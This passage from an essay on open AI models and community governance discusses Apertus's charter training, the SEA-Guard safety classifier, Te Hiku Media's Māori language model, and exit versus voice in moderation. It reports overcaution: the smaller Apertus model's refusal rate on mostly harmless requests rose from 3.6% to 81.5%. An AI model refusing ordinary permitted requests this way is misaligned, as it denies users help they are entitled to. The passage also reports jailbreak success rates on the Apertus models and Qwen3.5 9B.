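This took two hours on 128 specialised chips, or 256 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a similar run would cost about $770. The main training that turned the previous version into this one took roughly 225,000 chip-hours, almost 900 times as much, so changing a model's values is cheap if somebody else has paid for the model.

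Training a model to follow a charter still takes skill. Xu and colleagues adjusted their instructions by hand over several runs. When they first tried the charter stage on the larger model, it got worse at mathematics, so they released that model without the charter stage. They later traced the problem to mismatched settings. The smaller model's training used Alibaba's Qwen as a second model, so even a national project relied on a foreign company's model to interpret its charter. Apertus followed the charter better when it criticised its own answers, but lost about 3% on mathematics.

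The results on ordinary safety tests were mixed. The table compares the smaller model with its predecessor and a Qwen model of similar size.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded, including jailbreaks | 35.2% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Toxic text in a multilingual test | 4.7% | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| Score on ToxiGen, a test about hateful language (higher is better) | 70.4% | 81.8% | 74.8% |

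Apertus also became much more cautious after its reinforcement, preference and charter training. The smaller model's refusal rate on a set of mostly harmless requests that look dangerous rose from 3.6% to 81.5%. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the exact figure is not very informative, but Xu and colleagues list excessive refusal among the model's limitations. A publicly written charter can evidently produce behaviour that Pistilli calls paternalistic. However, a Swiss hospital could retrain Apertus to refuse less, an option ChatGPT's users don't have.

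Apertus also offers a real counterpart to the imaginary dialect model. Its developers gave it extra training in Romansh, a national language of Switzerland with few speakers. Bilingual raters, who didn't know which model had produced each text, scored its translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, at 77.1 out of 100. EuroLLM, a larger European model, scored 3.5. The raters came from the research team and its contacts, and they judged translation rather than safety, but a safety system has to understand a language before it can apply any rule in it. A locally built model doesn't necessarily know more about its own country, however. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the larger first-generation base model scored 60.2% on a test of facts about Switzerland, while a Chinese model of similar size scored 72.7%.

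In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) describe a safety classifier built in South-East Asia around regional customs and politics. They used AI models to write and label about 870,000 examples in each language, covering 53 topics such as food, festivals and religion. They tested the classifier on their own benchmark of culturally sensitive texts. Singapore's National Research Foundation funded the benchmark. The scores, out of 100, summarise precision and recall across all thresholds.

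| Classifier | Maker | Users' requests | Chatbots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 12B | Regional team | 80.0 | 74.3 |
| ShieldGemma 27B (open) | Google | 78.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (open) | Alibaba | 74.6 | 72.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation (closed) | OpenAI | 66.9 | Not tested |
| Model Armor (closed) | Google | 59.0 | 64.2 |

SEA-Guard clearly beat the closed services, but its lead over the best general open classifier was only two points on requests and one and a half on answers. SEA-Guard may also have benefited from being designed by the same group as the test.

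The team hired 32 native speakers, who each reviewed 100 training examples. They judged about 80% to be of high quality and 8% to be both poorly written and poorly labelled. This was useful quality control, but AI models had already chosen the labels, and the 3,200 examples checked were a tiny fraction of the total. The work gave people from the region some influence over the classifier without giving the public a say in its rules. It also left out Khmer, Lao and hundreds of other languages, because no suitable test existed for them.

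Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in a small New Zealand town, involved its community more directly. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) reports that it asked for the community's consent before building a model to help revive the Māori language, and that 2,500 people supplied 310 hours of recordings in ten days. Te Hiku trained the model on its own hardware with open-source tools, but put the recordings under a licence meant to stop others from using them against the community. This suggests that a community sometimes needs to restrict what it shares to stay in control.

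### The freedom to leave and the right to vote

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in 1970 that people badly served by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. An open licence guarantees a form of exit. Anyone who dislikes a classifier's rules can copy the classifier and change the rules in their copy, but the licence doesn't give them a vote on the rules of the original.

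In the forum example, a small ethnic group, 10% of the users, rated a joke about itself 8 out of 10 for harm, but the average rating was 2, so the joke stayed up. If the forum's filter is open, the group can start a stricter forum of its own. But the joke remains on the old one, where the average rating falls to 1.3 once the group leaves. Its members then have a safer place to talk, but they lose what little influence they had over how everyone else talks about them.

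Exit works well for a support group whose rules mainly affect its own members, but badly for rules that everyone needs to obey, such as those against child abuse images. This is because the people most likely to leave are those who want to break the rules. Such rules need an authority that can make decisions for people who disagree.

Shared governance would need rules for who may vote, which decisions a majority may not impose on a minority, how people can appeal, and who pays for the work. Kostakis and Tympas want workers and affected communities to make decisions as equals with governments, and public money to go directly to community projects. They don't explain how to choose representatives for these groups or what happens when communities disagree. Smith and colleagues held a workshop on these questions with people from several sectors. They found that even participants sympathetic to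 openness disagreed about whether it was valuable in itself or as a means to something else, whether it should be compulsory, and whether it was enough without governance.

A closed developer could also share decisions, as Anthropic did on a small scale when it trained a model on principles that the public had voted for. But only users of an open system can take a copy and leave if they are ignored, which gives whoever runs it a reason to listen. That threat is credible only if they can afford to run the copy, and the volunteers who relied on IFTAS could not afford even to keep the service they had.
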